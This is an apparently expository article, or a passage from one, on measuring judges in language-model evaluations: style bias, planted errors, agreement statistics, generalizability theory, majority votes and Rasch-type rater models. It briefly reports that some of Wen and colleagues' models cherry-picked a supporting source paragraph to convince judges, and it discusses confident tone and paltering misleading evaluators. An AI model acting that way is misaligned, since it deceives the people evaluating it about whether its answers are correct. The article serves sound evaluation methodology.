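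Miroyan and colleagues found that the coefficient for length was only 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact, less than half its overall value. In Hosking and colleagues' study, judges liked longer texts only until they became repetitive. People evidently don't always prefer length for its own sake, so a regression that removes the effect of length from a leaderboard may also remove credit for useful detail.

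But the reply doesn't apply to every preference for form. A reasonable test is whether the reader would still want the feature after checking the answer. Someone who learns that a recipe works will still want its clear layout, but someone who finds that none of the links in an answer supports its claim will have no use for them. Confidence is useful only if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, and there is no sign of this in the small sample that Hosking and colleagues checked.

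A preference for a confident tone is an error only if the evaluation is meant to measure correctness rather than which assistant people enjoy using.

### Making judges harder to persuade

The simplest remedy is to ask about correctness and style separately, preferably by having different people answer each question. Separate boxes on one form are not enough, because a judge's overall impression affects both ratings. If the same people must do both, they should check for errors before giving an overall score. In Hosking and colleagues' study, judges who had also marked errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors than the scores of judges who hadn't.

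Organizers can also extract an answer's factual claims and give the people who check correctness only a list of them in plain sentences, which removes the confident tone and the formatting. The list also hides paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, so at least one judge should read the complete answer.

Judges need enough time to check answers against the source. Organizers can find out how much by letting a few experts work without a time limit. In 300 minutes, a judge can evaluate 100 answers at three minutes each or 20 answers at 15 minutes each. Evaluating 100 answers reduces random error, but if the source takes 15 minutes to read, the three-minute judgments mostly reflect how convincing the answers are.

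Good sources save judges some of the time they spend checking answers, although Jain and colleagues' experiments suggest that sources don't always improve accuracy. The model being tested shouldn't choose the sources, because it can quote the one paragraph that seems to support its answer, as some of Wen and colleagues' models did. Judges can open each cited page and record whether it supports the claim before they give a preference.

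None of these measures shows whether judges still accept wrong answers. To find out, organizers can also mix the planted errors described earlier for screening judges, along with the correct originals, into the evaluation itself. The share of planted errors that judges accept directly measures their credulity.

To measure the effect of style, researchers can write a plain and an assertive version of each answer and show each judge only one. Suppose judges accept 40% of planted errors in the plain style and 60% in the assertive style. The meaning of this difference depends on how often they reject correct answers in each style.

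| Style | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Assertive, if judges only become more lenient | 60% | 9% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Assertive, if judges also discriminate less well | 60% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

If judges have only become more lenient, it may help to tell them how common errors are or that missing one has serious consequences. If their d′ (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) has fallen, they need better sources or more time, because a warning will mostly make them reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 planted errors in each style, assuming independent verdicts, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success.

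To plant realistic errors, organizers can copy the kinds that Wen and colleagues' judges missed, such as an invented statistic, a quotation that leaves out the next sentence, or a program that fails only on unusual inputs.

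## Measuring how far judges agree, and how many are needed

The estimate of 95 planted errors per style assumed that every verdict is independent. But one judge's verdicts tend to lean the same way, and different judges miss the same errors. To gauge how reliable the verdicts are, organizers usually start by having two or more judges score the same answers and measuring how often they agree.

### Four measures of agreement

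Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Some of this agreement is luck, since two judges who each pass half the answers at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement we'd expect if each judge kept the same share of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative if the judges agree less often than they would by chance.

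On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts large gaps more heavily, usually by squaring them, so that a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one:

weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared gap observed) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It calculates Dₑ from all the judges' scores pooled together, rather than from each judge's scores separately. It also works with any number of judges and with missing scores, so it suits online evaluations where each judge sees only a few of the answers. The table follows *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures.

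| Data | Measure |
|---|---|
| Two judges, categories such as pass and fail | Cohen's kappa |
| Two judges, ordered scores such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more judges, categories, equal numbers of verdicts per item | Fleiss' kappa, an extension of Cohen's |
| Any number of judges, any kind of scale, missing scores | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Any categories, as a supplement | Percent agreement |

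The choice of agreement measure can greatly change the result. Suppose one judge gives the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, and a second judge always scores one point lower. Their percent agreement is zero and their kappa is −0.23, but their weighted kappa is 0.71, their alpha (with squared gaps) is 0.67, and the correlation between their scores is 1. If the organizers only want to rank the answers, they can use either judge. If a score of 4 has to mean the same thing whoever gives it, the judges need more training or their scores need correcting.

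### When nearly every answer passes

Kappa also depends on how many answers pass. In both columns below, two judges check 200 answers and agree on 85% of them.

| | Each judge passes half | Each judge passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 85 | 165 |
| Only one passes it | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail it | 85 | 5 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Two judges who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), so 85% agreement is barely better than chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an extreme case in which two judges agree on 90% of items but have a kappa of −0.05, because each rejects 5% of the items and they never reject the same one.

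Safety evaluations often have this problem because most answers are harmless, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Another option is Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to skew. AC1 is 0.82 for the second pair of judges. But the usual labels for kappa values, such as "substantial", don't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

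Whether a kappa of 0.17 is too low a score depends on what the judges are for. Of the 35 answers that at least one judge failed, both failed only five. If the aim is to find bad answers, the kappa is a fair warning and the AC1 of 0.82 is misleadingly high. However, the low kappa doesn't show that these judges are less skilled than the first pair. Two judges who are each right 92% of the time and err independently will have a kappa of about 0.71 if half the answers are good and 0.18 if nearly 98% are good.

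Shankar and Bangdiwala mention a simple remedy from earlier work, reporting agreement on passes and on fails separately. In the second column, the other judge matched 92% of "pass" verdicts but only 25% of "fail" verdicts. Skew also makes kappa less certain. With 200 answers, its 95% confidence interval is 0.60 to 0.80 in the first column and roughly −0.02 to 0.36 in the second.

### More judges or more prompts

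These coefficients measure disagreement between judges, but a comparison of models also depends on which prompts the organizers chose. Generalizability theory, a method from psychometrics, splits the variance of the scores among judges, prompts and other sources in a single analysis.

Suppose every judge scores every system's answer to every prompt. Some of the variance comes from real differences between systems. Some comes from prompts that are hard for all systems and from judges who are strict with all of them, but this cancels out when we compare systems. The interactions don't cancel. A model may write good emails and poor poems (a system-by-prompt interaction), or one judge may enjoy a model's jokes while another doesn't (a system-by-judge interaction). With P prompts and J judges, the error that remains in the comparison is

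error = σ²(system × prompt)/P + σ²(system × judge)/J + σ²(rest)/(P × J)

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them:

G = σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + error]

In an invented example, the variances are 0.10 for systems, 0.40 for system by prompt, 0.05 for system by judge and 0.60 for the rest. The organizers can collect 400 ratings per system, so the last term of the error is always 0.60/400, or 0.0015.

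| Design | Error from prompts | Error from judges | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 40 judges | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| 20 prompts, 20 judges | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.81 |
| 50 prompts, 8 judges | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.86 |
| 100 prompts, 4 judges | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.85 |
| 400 prompts, 1 judge | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.66 |

For a fixed number of ratings, the error is smallest when prompts and judges contribute equally to it. This happens when the ratio of prompts to judges equals the ratio of their interaction variances. Here that ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8, which gives about 57 prompts and 7 judges. An organizer who had measured only agreement between judges would not have known to add prompts.

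The variances have to come from a pilot study, and a small pilot gives poor estimates. In an example with simulated scores from three AI judges, Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, estimates the variance in the judges' strictness at 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) give a real example from automated essay scoring in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. They collected 120 texts from 30 American college students learning Chinese, each of whom wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained human graders and seven language models scored every text. Here the students correspond to the systems, and the writing tasks to the prompts.

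For the email replies, the reliability of one human grader was 0.85 if only the task at hand mattered, but 0.535 if the score was also meant to indicate how the student would do on other email tasks.

| Source of variance (email replies, human graders) | Size |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.504 |
| Student × task | 0.297 |
| Student × grader | 0.054 |
| Rest | 0.088 |

Students who did well on one email often did less well on the other. If the task is fixed, this variation counts as a real difference between students, and the coefficient is (0.504 + 0.297)/0.943, or 0.85. If the task could have been another one, the variation counts as error, and the coefficient falls to 0.504/0.943, or 0.53. On these figures, adding a second grader would raise it to about 0.58, and adding a second task would raise it to about 0.67. For the language models, the coefficient was 0.65 with the task fixed and 0.29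 otherwise. With only 30 students and two tasks of each type, all these estimates are rough. But they suggest that organizers who find excellent agreement on 20 prompts still know little about how the models would rank on 20 others.

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows how far agreement and generalizability can diverge. The 63 specialists who rated mathematics lessons in the study had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to align their standards, yet the generalizability of their ratings was only 0.114. Language models trained on lesson transcripts agreed with the specialists better than the specialists agreed with one another, which by the usual standards would make the models superhuman. But on the quality of teachers' explanations, the models' generalizability was zero, so their ratings did not consistently distinguish one teacher from another.

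### What a majority vote adds

Judges can also agree and be wrong. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who worked hard to get high agreement on the level of violence in television programs. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Strict rules can make judges consistent by having them ignore what viewers mean by violence.

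Kishore's simulation included AI judges that gave longer texts higher scores than human judges did. The AI scores had a generalizability of 0.93 and agreed with the human scores about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with text length.

Taking a majority vote seems to offer a way from agreement to accuracy. If five judges are each right with probability p and err independently, the majority is right with probability

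10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five judges are right. For p = 75%, they add up to 90%.

In the first round of fact-checking by Jain and colleagues, single judges were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, with about 5.5 judges per sentence, were right only 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to the paper's appendix). Ties, which counted as "inaccurate", and uneven numbers of ratings can't explain much of the shortfall from what independent judges would achieve. If the number of ratings per sentence had varied at random around 5.5, independent judges would still have reached about 88%.

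More likely, judges tend to be wrong about the same sentences. Some claims are hard for everyone, and a false claim that many websites repeat will mislead most people who look it up. Judges also make the same mistakes when they share rules of thumb, like those people use to spot machine text. The table compares three invented sets of sentences on which individual judges average 75% accuracy.

| Judges' accuracy on the sentences | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Very large panel |
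|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every sentence | 90% | Over 99% | 100% |
| 95% on half, 55% on the other half | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| 90% on seven in ten, 40% on the rest | 79% | 75% | 70% |

Jain and colleagues' main result fits either of the last two rows. In the second row, the hard sentences are difficult but don't mislead most judges, so adding judges slowly helps. In the third, some sentences mislead most judges, and a larger panel becomes more certain of the wrong answer. Comparing panels of different sizes on items with reference labels can distinguish these cases, but a single accuracy figure for panels of five can't.

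Higher agreement can be a bad sign here. Two judges agree 62.5% of the time in the first row and 73% in the third, although single judges are equally accurate in both. Judges in the third row agree more because they tend to be right or wrong on the same items, which is why the vote adds so little there.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) prove in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that when two systems are compared by how often they match human labels, a single judge's labels can put them in the right order while the majority vote of three judges puts them in the wrong order. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) points out that agreement statistics can't show how inaccurate raters are or in what way.

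### How much a thousand ratings are worth

If one judge rates many answers, those ratings are not independent either. Survey researchers have long dealt with the same problem in interviewers. People who talk to the same interviewer give slightly similar answers, perhaps because of how that interviewer reads the questions. The *design effect* is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance of an average:

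design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of interviews per interviewer, or ratings per judge. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between interviewers or judges.

Even a small ρ matters when m is large. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports that the median ρ is usually below 0.02. If each interviewer does 50 interviews, a ρ of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1.98, which means the variance nearly doubles and confidence intervals become about 40% wider.

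Researchers often ignore interviewer effects. *The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating them, describes a large American telephone health survey in which some state averages had design effects of 10 or more. More than 1,000 publications had used the data, and a review found no evidence that many of them had accounted for interviewer effects.

Jain and colleagues used at most 28 ratings from each judge. Assuming that ρ, the correlation between ratings from the same judge, is 0.05, the design effect for judges who gave all 28 would be 1 + 27 × 0.05, or 2.35. A thousand ratings would then carry as much information as about 426 independent ones, and a confidence interval that ignored this would be too narrow by about a third. The true ρ could well be higher than in surveys, because judges supply the answers themselves, while interviewers only ask the questions.

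The right value of ρ depends on the claim being made. For one system's average score, ρ reflects differences in how strict the judges are, so it is often large. If every judge rates both systems in a comparison, ρ should be calculated from the differences between the scores each judge gives the two systems.

The formula also works for several verdicts on one item, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows for repeated verdicts by language models. In the last row of the majority-vote table, the correlation between judges' errors is 0.28. Five verdicts on a sentence are therefore equivalent to only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.28) ≈ 2.4 independent verdicts, and adding more verdicts cannot raise this number above 1/0.28 ≈ 3.6.

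For a fixed number of ratings, then, it's best to have many judges who each do a little. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for training data, where in theory each judge should rate only one example. In practice, recruiting and training a judge costs money. If that costs as much as R ratings, the most efficient number of ratings per judge is

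m = √[R × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With R = 10, this comes to about 14 ratings per judge when ρ = 0.05 and about six when ρ = 0.20. Organizers may still want more ratings from each judge, because they can't tell from one or two scores whether a judge is strict or careless.

Published estimates of how many judges an evaluation needs vary widely. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated the best number of judges per item for detecting a difference between systems. When the calculation accounted for each judge's behavior across items, that number rose from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxicity ratings and from 40 to 100 on another dataset, DICES.

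In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared artificial voices in Indian languages, rankings became stable with about 200 judges for five systems but only about 100 for seven. Seven systems may have needed fewer judges because "stable" meant a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the final ranking. If two neighbors swap places, the correlation falls to 0.90 among five systems but only to 0.96 among seven, so a ranking of seven can contain one such swap and still count as stable.

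### Noise or a real difference of view

In the majority-vote calculation, there is one correct verdict, and any judge who disagrees with it is wrong. Researchers dispute whether disagreement about model outputs should be treated this way.

The case for treating disagreement as noise is strongest when a question has a correct answer. If one judge says a dose is safe and another says it isn't, they can't both be right. Kraus and Kroll list ordinary causes of such disagreement, including lapses of attention and unclear instructions. Organizers can fix the instructions, have the judges discuss the item, or take a majority vote. Noise also affects questions of taste, as with the judge who gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

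Disagreement between judges can be informative when a question depends on their own beliefs. Kraus and Kroll imagine judges who must separate religious opinion from fact. Nearly everyone will label "Easter is a Christian holiday" as fact. But people will differ over a remark about the misery in some men's eyes that ends with "Bless them!", and the differences will probably follow their backgrounds. A majority vote would make one answer official and hide the minority's view. Kraus and Kroll also reject treating every response as equally valid, because some will always be mistakes.

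Resnick and colleagues also ask whether an obvious mistake is worse than a borderline one. Suppose 90% of judges think that comment X breaks a website's rules, and 60% think that comment Y does. One automatic filter removes only X and another removes only Y. Compared with the majority's view, each filter is right half the time. Compared with individual judges, the first filter agrees with 90% of them on X and 40% on Y, an average of 65%, while the second averages 35%. Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing with individual judges whenever the question is subjective or obvious mistakes do more harm.

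That leaves questions that have a true answer and for which all mistakes are equally harmful. For these, organizers should use reference labels. If none exist, Resnick and colleagues find no theoretically justified way to score a system against human verdicts. They consider such cases uncommon, but the cases may be more common in evaluations of language models. For example, a wrong dose that most judges miss is at least as dangerous as one that most judges catch.

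Organizers can estimate how much disagreement is noise by giving judges the same items twice. Two judges with identical views and equal amounts of noise will agree with each other only as often as each agrees with their own earlier verdicts. In the preference study that repeated some comparisons after three days, people chose the same answer 68% of the time, as we'd expect if they followed their own leaning 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement of 68% between different judges would then be no evidence that their views differ. If different judges agreed only 56% of the time, about one pair of judges in three would have opposite leanings on a typical comparison, and a majority vote would hide that division.

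## Correcting rating scales for strict and lenient judges

Strict judges don't distort a comparison if every judge scores every system. But organizers often divide the outputs among the judges to save money, and one system may then get more of the strict judges than another. Exam boards have the same problem with essays, and psychometricians have developed models to correct for it.

### Quality minus severity

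The simplest case is a judge who calls each output good or bad. In the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the logit of a "good" verdict is the output's quality minus the judge's severity:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = θ − ρ

Here p is the chance that the judge calls the output good, θ is the output's quality and ρ is the judge's severity. When quality and severity are equal, the logit is zero and the chance is 50%. The table gives the chances for two outputs and two judges.

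| | Strict judge (severity +1) | Lenient judge (severity −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output A (quality 1) | 50% | 88% |
| Output B (quality 0) | 27% | 73% |

If the strict judge scores outputs like A and the lenient judge scores outputs like B, the B outputs get "good" verdicts 73% of the time and the A outputs 50%, even though A is better. When the same judge scores both, A's log-odds of a "good" verdict are exactly 1 higher than B's.

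To undo the reversal, we need to know how strict each judge is without already knowing how good the outputs are. This is possible if both judges score some of the same outputs. Take the outputs on which they disagree, and compare how often only the lenient judge (L) says "good" with how often only the strict judge (S) does. The ratio of the two chances is

e^(θ − ρ_L) / e^(θ − ρ_S) = e^(ρ_S − ρ_L)

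The quality θ cancels out. For these two judges the ratio is e², or about 7.4, so the lenient judge says "good" in 88% of their disagreements, regardless of the outputs' quality. We can therefore estimate the difference in severity by counting how often each judge said "good" when they disagreed.

Researchers can estimate only differences, because adding the same number to every quality and every severity leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore often set the average severity to zero. They can then convert each quality estimate into a "fair average", the score expected from a judge of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for essays by language learners. The fair averages are 73% for A and 50% for B, which restores the right order.

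### Dimensions and thresholds

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, extends this to rating scales and to several dimensions of quality. Its formula gives the odds of a score of k rather than k − 1:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

The difficulty δ is higher for dimensions where good scores are harder to get, such as factual accuracy. The threshold τ_k is the difficulty of the step from a score of k − 1 to k, so a five-point scale has four thresholds.

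Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a judge of severity 0 rates an output of quality 2 on a dimension of difficulty 0. The odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are e^(2 − 1.5), or 1.6, and the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are e^(2 − 0.5), or 4.5. Repeating this for the lower scores and making the chances add up to 100% gives a 57% chance of a 5, 35% of a 4 and 8% of a 3.

If each judge has their own thresholds, the model can also detect centrality. A judge whose thresholds are far apart gives a 5 only to very good outputs and a 1 only to very bad ones. Both judges in the next table have a severity of 0.

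| Thresholds | Average score, quality −2 | Average score, quality 2 | Chance of a 5, quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 57% |
| −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 5% |

The same difference in quality can be worth 3 points to one judge and 1.3 points to another. Margaret Wu simulated this effect for the journal issue that Eckes (2017) introduces in *Rater effects*. On a four-category scale with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2, 78% of the scores fell in the two middle categories. With the thresholds reversed to 2, 0 and −2, 8% did.

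### Overlap between judges

The model can't compare groups of judges who score no outputs in common. If one group scores only system A's outputs and another scores only system B's, low scores for A could mean that A is worse or that its judges are stricter. Raising both the quality of A's outputs and the severity of A's judges by one logit would leave every predicted score unchanged.

The judges don't all have to score the same outputs. If judges 1 and 2 score some of the same outputs, and judges 2 and 3 score some others in common, the statistical model can compare 1 with 3 through 2, though errors build up along the chain. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives three to five judges per output as an example of enough repetition, but warns that this won't help if separate groups of judges have no outputs in common.

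The correction is imprecise when judges have rated few of the same outputs. Suppose two judges share 40 outputs and disagree on 12, with the more lenient judge rating nine of those "good" and the stricter judge rating the other three "good". The estimated difference in severity is ln(9/3), or 1.1 logits, with a standard error of √(1/9 + 1/3), or 0.67. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.4, so adjusting the scores by 1.1 logits could add more error than it removes.

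Assigning outputs to judges at random helps because each system then gets, on average, a similar mix of strict and lenient judges. However, Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021) point out in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* that assignment in real testing programs is not random enough to remove differences in severity completely.

### Judges who don't fit

Fit statistics measure how closely a judge's scores match the statistical model's predictions. For each score, the researcher takes the difference between the actual and the expected score, divides it by the standard deviation that the model predicts, and squares the result. The average of these squares is called outfit. Infit is a similar average that gives less weight to outputs for which one score is almost certain under the model, so a single very unexpected score has less effect on it. Both statistics should be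 about 1 if the judge's scores fit the model.

If the rating model gives a judge an 88% chance of calling each output good, each "good" verdict contributes 0.14 to outfit and each "bad" verdict contributes 7.4. These contributions average 1 if the judge follows the model and about 3.8 if the judge tosses a coin. An outfit far below 1 means the judge's verdicts are more predictable than the model implies.

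A flag is a reason to review a judge's work, but not enough to dismiss them. Wu analyzed 886 university entrance essays that 20 judges had scored from 0 to 8, with two judges per essay. The most severe and most lenient judges were more than a point apart. She also estimated each judge's discrimination, meaning how sharply their scores rise with essay quality. A judge with high discrimination gives weak essays lower scores than other judges do, and good essays higher ones. A program that only compares judges with the group would send this judge for retraining, but Wu argues that the judge who differs most from the others may be the best.

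Wu's estimates of judges' discrimination ranged from 0.85 to 24. The highest are probably very imprecise, because each judge scored only about 89 essays on average. But her data suggest that judges differ in more than strictness, whereas the ordinary many-facet model assumes they are all equally discriminating.

That assumption matters when experts and crowd workers score the same outputs. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to scores for 1,600 summaries from three experts and five crowd workers, and separately to scores from language models. Quality estimates from the seven largest language models correlated at 0.41 with estimates from all eight people, but at 0.69 with estimates from the three experts alone. Adjusting for the crowd workers' severity evidently didn't make their scores equivalent to the experts'.

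*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a judge's severity can also change over time. If a judge becomes stricter over a long session, subtracting a single severity value won't fully correct their ratings. Organizers can detect this change by having the judge rate a few earlier outputs again near the end of the session. They should also shuffle the order of the systems' outputs so that the change doesn't affect one system more than another.

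### Fifteen judges and 19 summarization systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for its early research on learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained judges scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models with different kinds of training, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

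The judges didn't agree closely. On the 371 summaries that had at least two judges, weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Exact agreement on accuracy was 68.5%. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to skewed scores, since most judges gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence.

Most judges' severities were near zero. Judges 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while judges 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Judge 10 also had widely spread thresholds for many systems, a sign of centrality. One sentence in the paper links centrality to closely spaced thresholds, but its analysis uses the correct rule. The researchers also identify judges 4, 10 and 12 as the three who didn't give mostly high scores. These three may have been the most careful judges if the others gave 7s because they couldn't tell the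 summaries apart.

The ranking of the systems depended on the analysis:

- By average raw score, the best language model was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of the same kind of news came second, and a model of the same size trained on human feedback came third.
- In a Rasch-type model that ignored differences between judges, the human-feedback model overtook the news-trained one but stayed behind T5.
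- In the many-facet model, that human-feedback model and a smaller one, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat all the other models and the human-written summaries. T5 and the news-trained model came next.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent the systems, and that some look strong only because lenient judges scored them.

This conclusion depends on whether the corrected scores are on the same scale. The researchers fitted the model to each system separately because they couldn't estimate a version that included all the systems as a further facet. Each fit has its own zero point, so equally good systems can get different corrected scores.

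Suppose that systems A and B both have a quality of 0.5. Judges with severities of 0 and 1 score A, and judges with severities of −1 and 0 score B. If each system's scores are fitted separately, with the average severity of its judges set to zero, the estimated severities are −0.5 and 0.5 for both pairs. The estimated quality is then 0 for A and 1 for B, because the correction adjusts for differences within each pair of judges but not for the difference between the pairs.

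The danger was smaller than in this example because most judges scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so the systems had largely the same judges. Strict judges therefore lowered the systems' raw scores by similar amounts, and correcting for strictness should have changed the ranking very little. It is hard to see how lenient judges could have favored some systems as much as the researchers suggest.

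Sparse data could explain part of the change. Each system had about 332 ratings on average, while the seven-point scale required estimating six thresholds for each of up to 15 judges. Many of those thresholds involve low scores that the judges rarely gave. Many summaries had only one judge, and only about 20 per system (371 in total) had more than one. Comparing the severity of 15 judges requires at least 14 links between pairs who rated the same summary, so the estimates must have been rough. The estimates for the same judge did vary noticeably from system to system.

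A better test would estimate one severity per judge from all the summaries, then average the quality estimates for each system's summaries. This doesn't require a separate facet for systems, which is hard to estimate because each summary belongs to only one system, making a good system hard to distinguish from a set of good summaries. Until someone runs that analysis, the new ranking is weak evidence that the human-feedback models were better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept.

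### Human and machine judges on one scale

Researchers can align two separate scales if the scales share something, such as a judge. In the example of systems A and B, the judge with a severity of 0 scored both systems, and the estimate of that judge's severity was −0.5 in A's fit and 0.5 in B's. Lowering every estimate in B's fit by one logit makes the two severities match and gives both systems the same quality. Psychometricians call this shift a linking constant.

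Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this method to compare people with language models as judges of hateful comments. The comments came from social media users rather than models, but the statistical problem is the same. In an earlier project, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 comments on ten questions, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of those comments. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' answers alone and lined it up with the human scale by giving the sentiment question the same difficulty on both. The two scales ordered the comments very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but a comment had to be much higher on the scale for the models than for people to agree that it was dehumanizing, violent or genocidal.

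To compare severity directly, the researchers held the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people, and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median person, which here means they were more likely to call a comment hateful.

A single severity estimate per model did not fully describe the differences. For 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The language models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but tended to be less likely than expected to choose more hateful answers on the dehumanization, violence and genocide questions. Subtracting one number from all of a model's ratings would therefore overcorrect some questions and undercorrect others. Reversing the order of the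 questions also made four of the models significantly more severe, lowering their odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by 24 to 46%.

The three most extreme questions were faulty. The models' thresholds on them were out of order, which means that some intermediate answers were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The usual remedy is to merge neighboring answers. The models' agreement did not reveal this fault, since Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 on the question about violence.

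Judges may also be strict on one dimension and lenient on another, or use some points of the scale inconsistently. Organizers can check for this with the same methods, but they need more outputs rated by several judges, because they have to estimate how strict each judge is on each dimension.

### Several judges for the same answer

The many-facet model understates the uncertainty in its estimates when several judges score the same answer. Suppose a system answers 20 prompts and 50 judges score every answer. The usual calculation treats the 1,000 scores as independent evidence about the system, although there are only 20 answers. It therefore leaves out the error from the choice of prompts. Generalizability theory includes this error.

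Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, fix this by modeling an "ideal rating" for each answer, the score that a perfectly consistent and unbiased judge would give it. The quality of the person or system determines how likely each ideal rating is, and the judges' scores scatter around that rating.

Suppose, as a simplification, that ideal ratings are normally distributed across answers with a variance of 0.5, and that judges' scores for one answer are also normally distributed with a variance of 0.5. With 20 answers and R judges for each, the correct standard error of the system's average is √(0.5/20 + 0.5/(20R)). Treating all the scores as independent gives √(1/(20R)), which is too small whenever there is more than one judge per answer.

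| Judges per answer | Standard error, scores treated as independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

With 50 judges, the first calculation understates the margin of error by a factor of five. The correct margin can't fall below 0.158 unless the system answers more prompts, however many judges take part. In simulations with the hierarchical model, Casabianca and Wolfe found that the number of questions affected accuracy most, while the number of scores per answer hardly mattered.

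In the hierarchical model, each judge has a bias φ and a variability ψ. If the ideal rating is ξ, the chance that the judge gives a score of k is proportional to

exp{−[k − (ξ + φ)]² / (2ψ²)}

A judge whose bias is between −0.5 and 0.5 is more likely to give the ideal rating than any other score. A judge's variability measures how widely their scores scatter.

Patz and colleagues fitted the model to 557 fifth-graders' answers to mathematics questions in Florida. In an analysis of three of the questions, judge 16 had a bias of −0.25 and a variability of 0.72. Under the formula, when an answer deserves a 2 on a 0-to-4 scale, this judge gives it a 2 about 52% of the time, a 1 about 32% and a 3 about 12%. Judge 38, with a variability of 0.06, almost always gives it a 2, but the ordinary many-facet model treats both judges as equally reliable.

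Patz and colleagues also compared the two models on simulated scores for 500 students. The many-facet model gave narrower ranges for the students' abilities, but those ranges missed the true values for the best and the worst student. The hierarchical model's wider ranges included both. However, the researchers had generated the scores from the hierarchical model, so it was bound to do well. Song, LeBeau and Lee later found that the hierarchical model consistently beat a model without judge effects, but they too had used it to simulate the scores.

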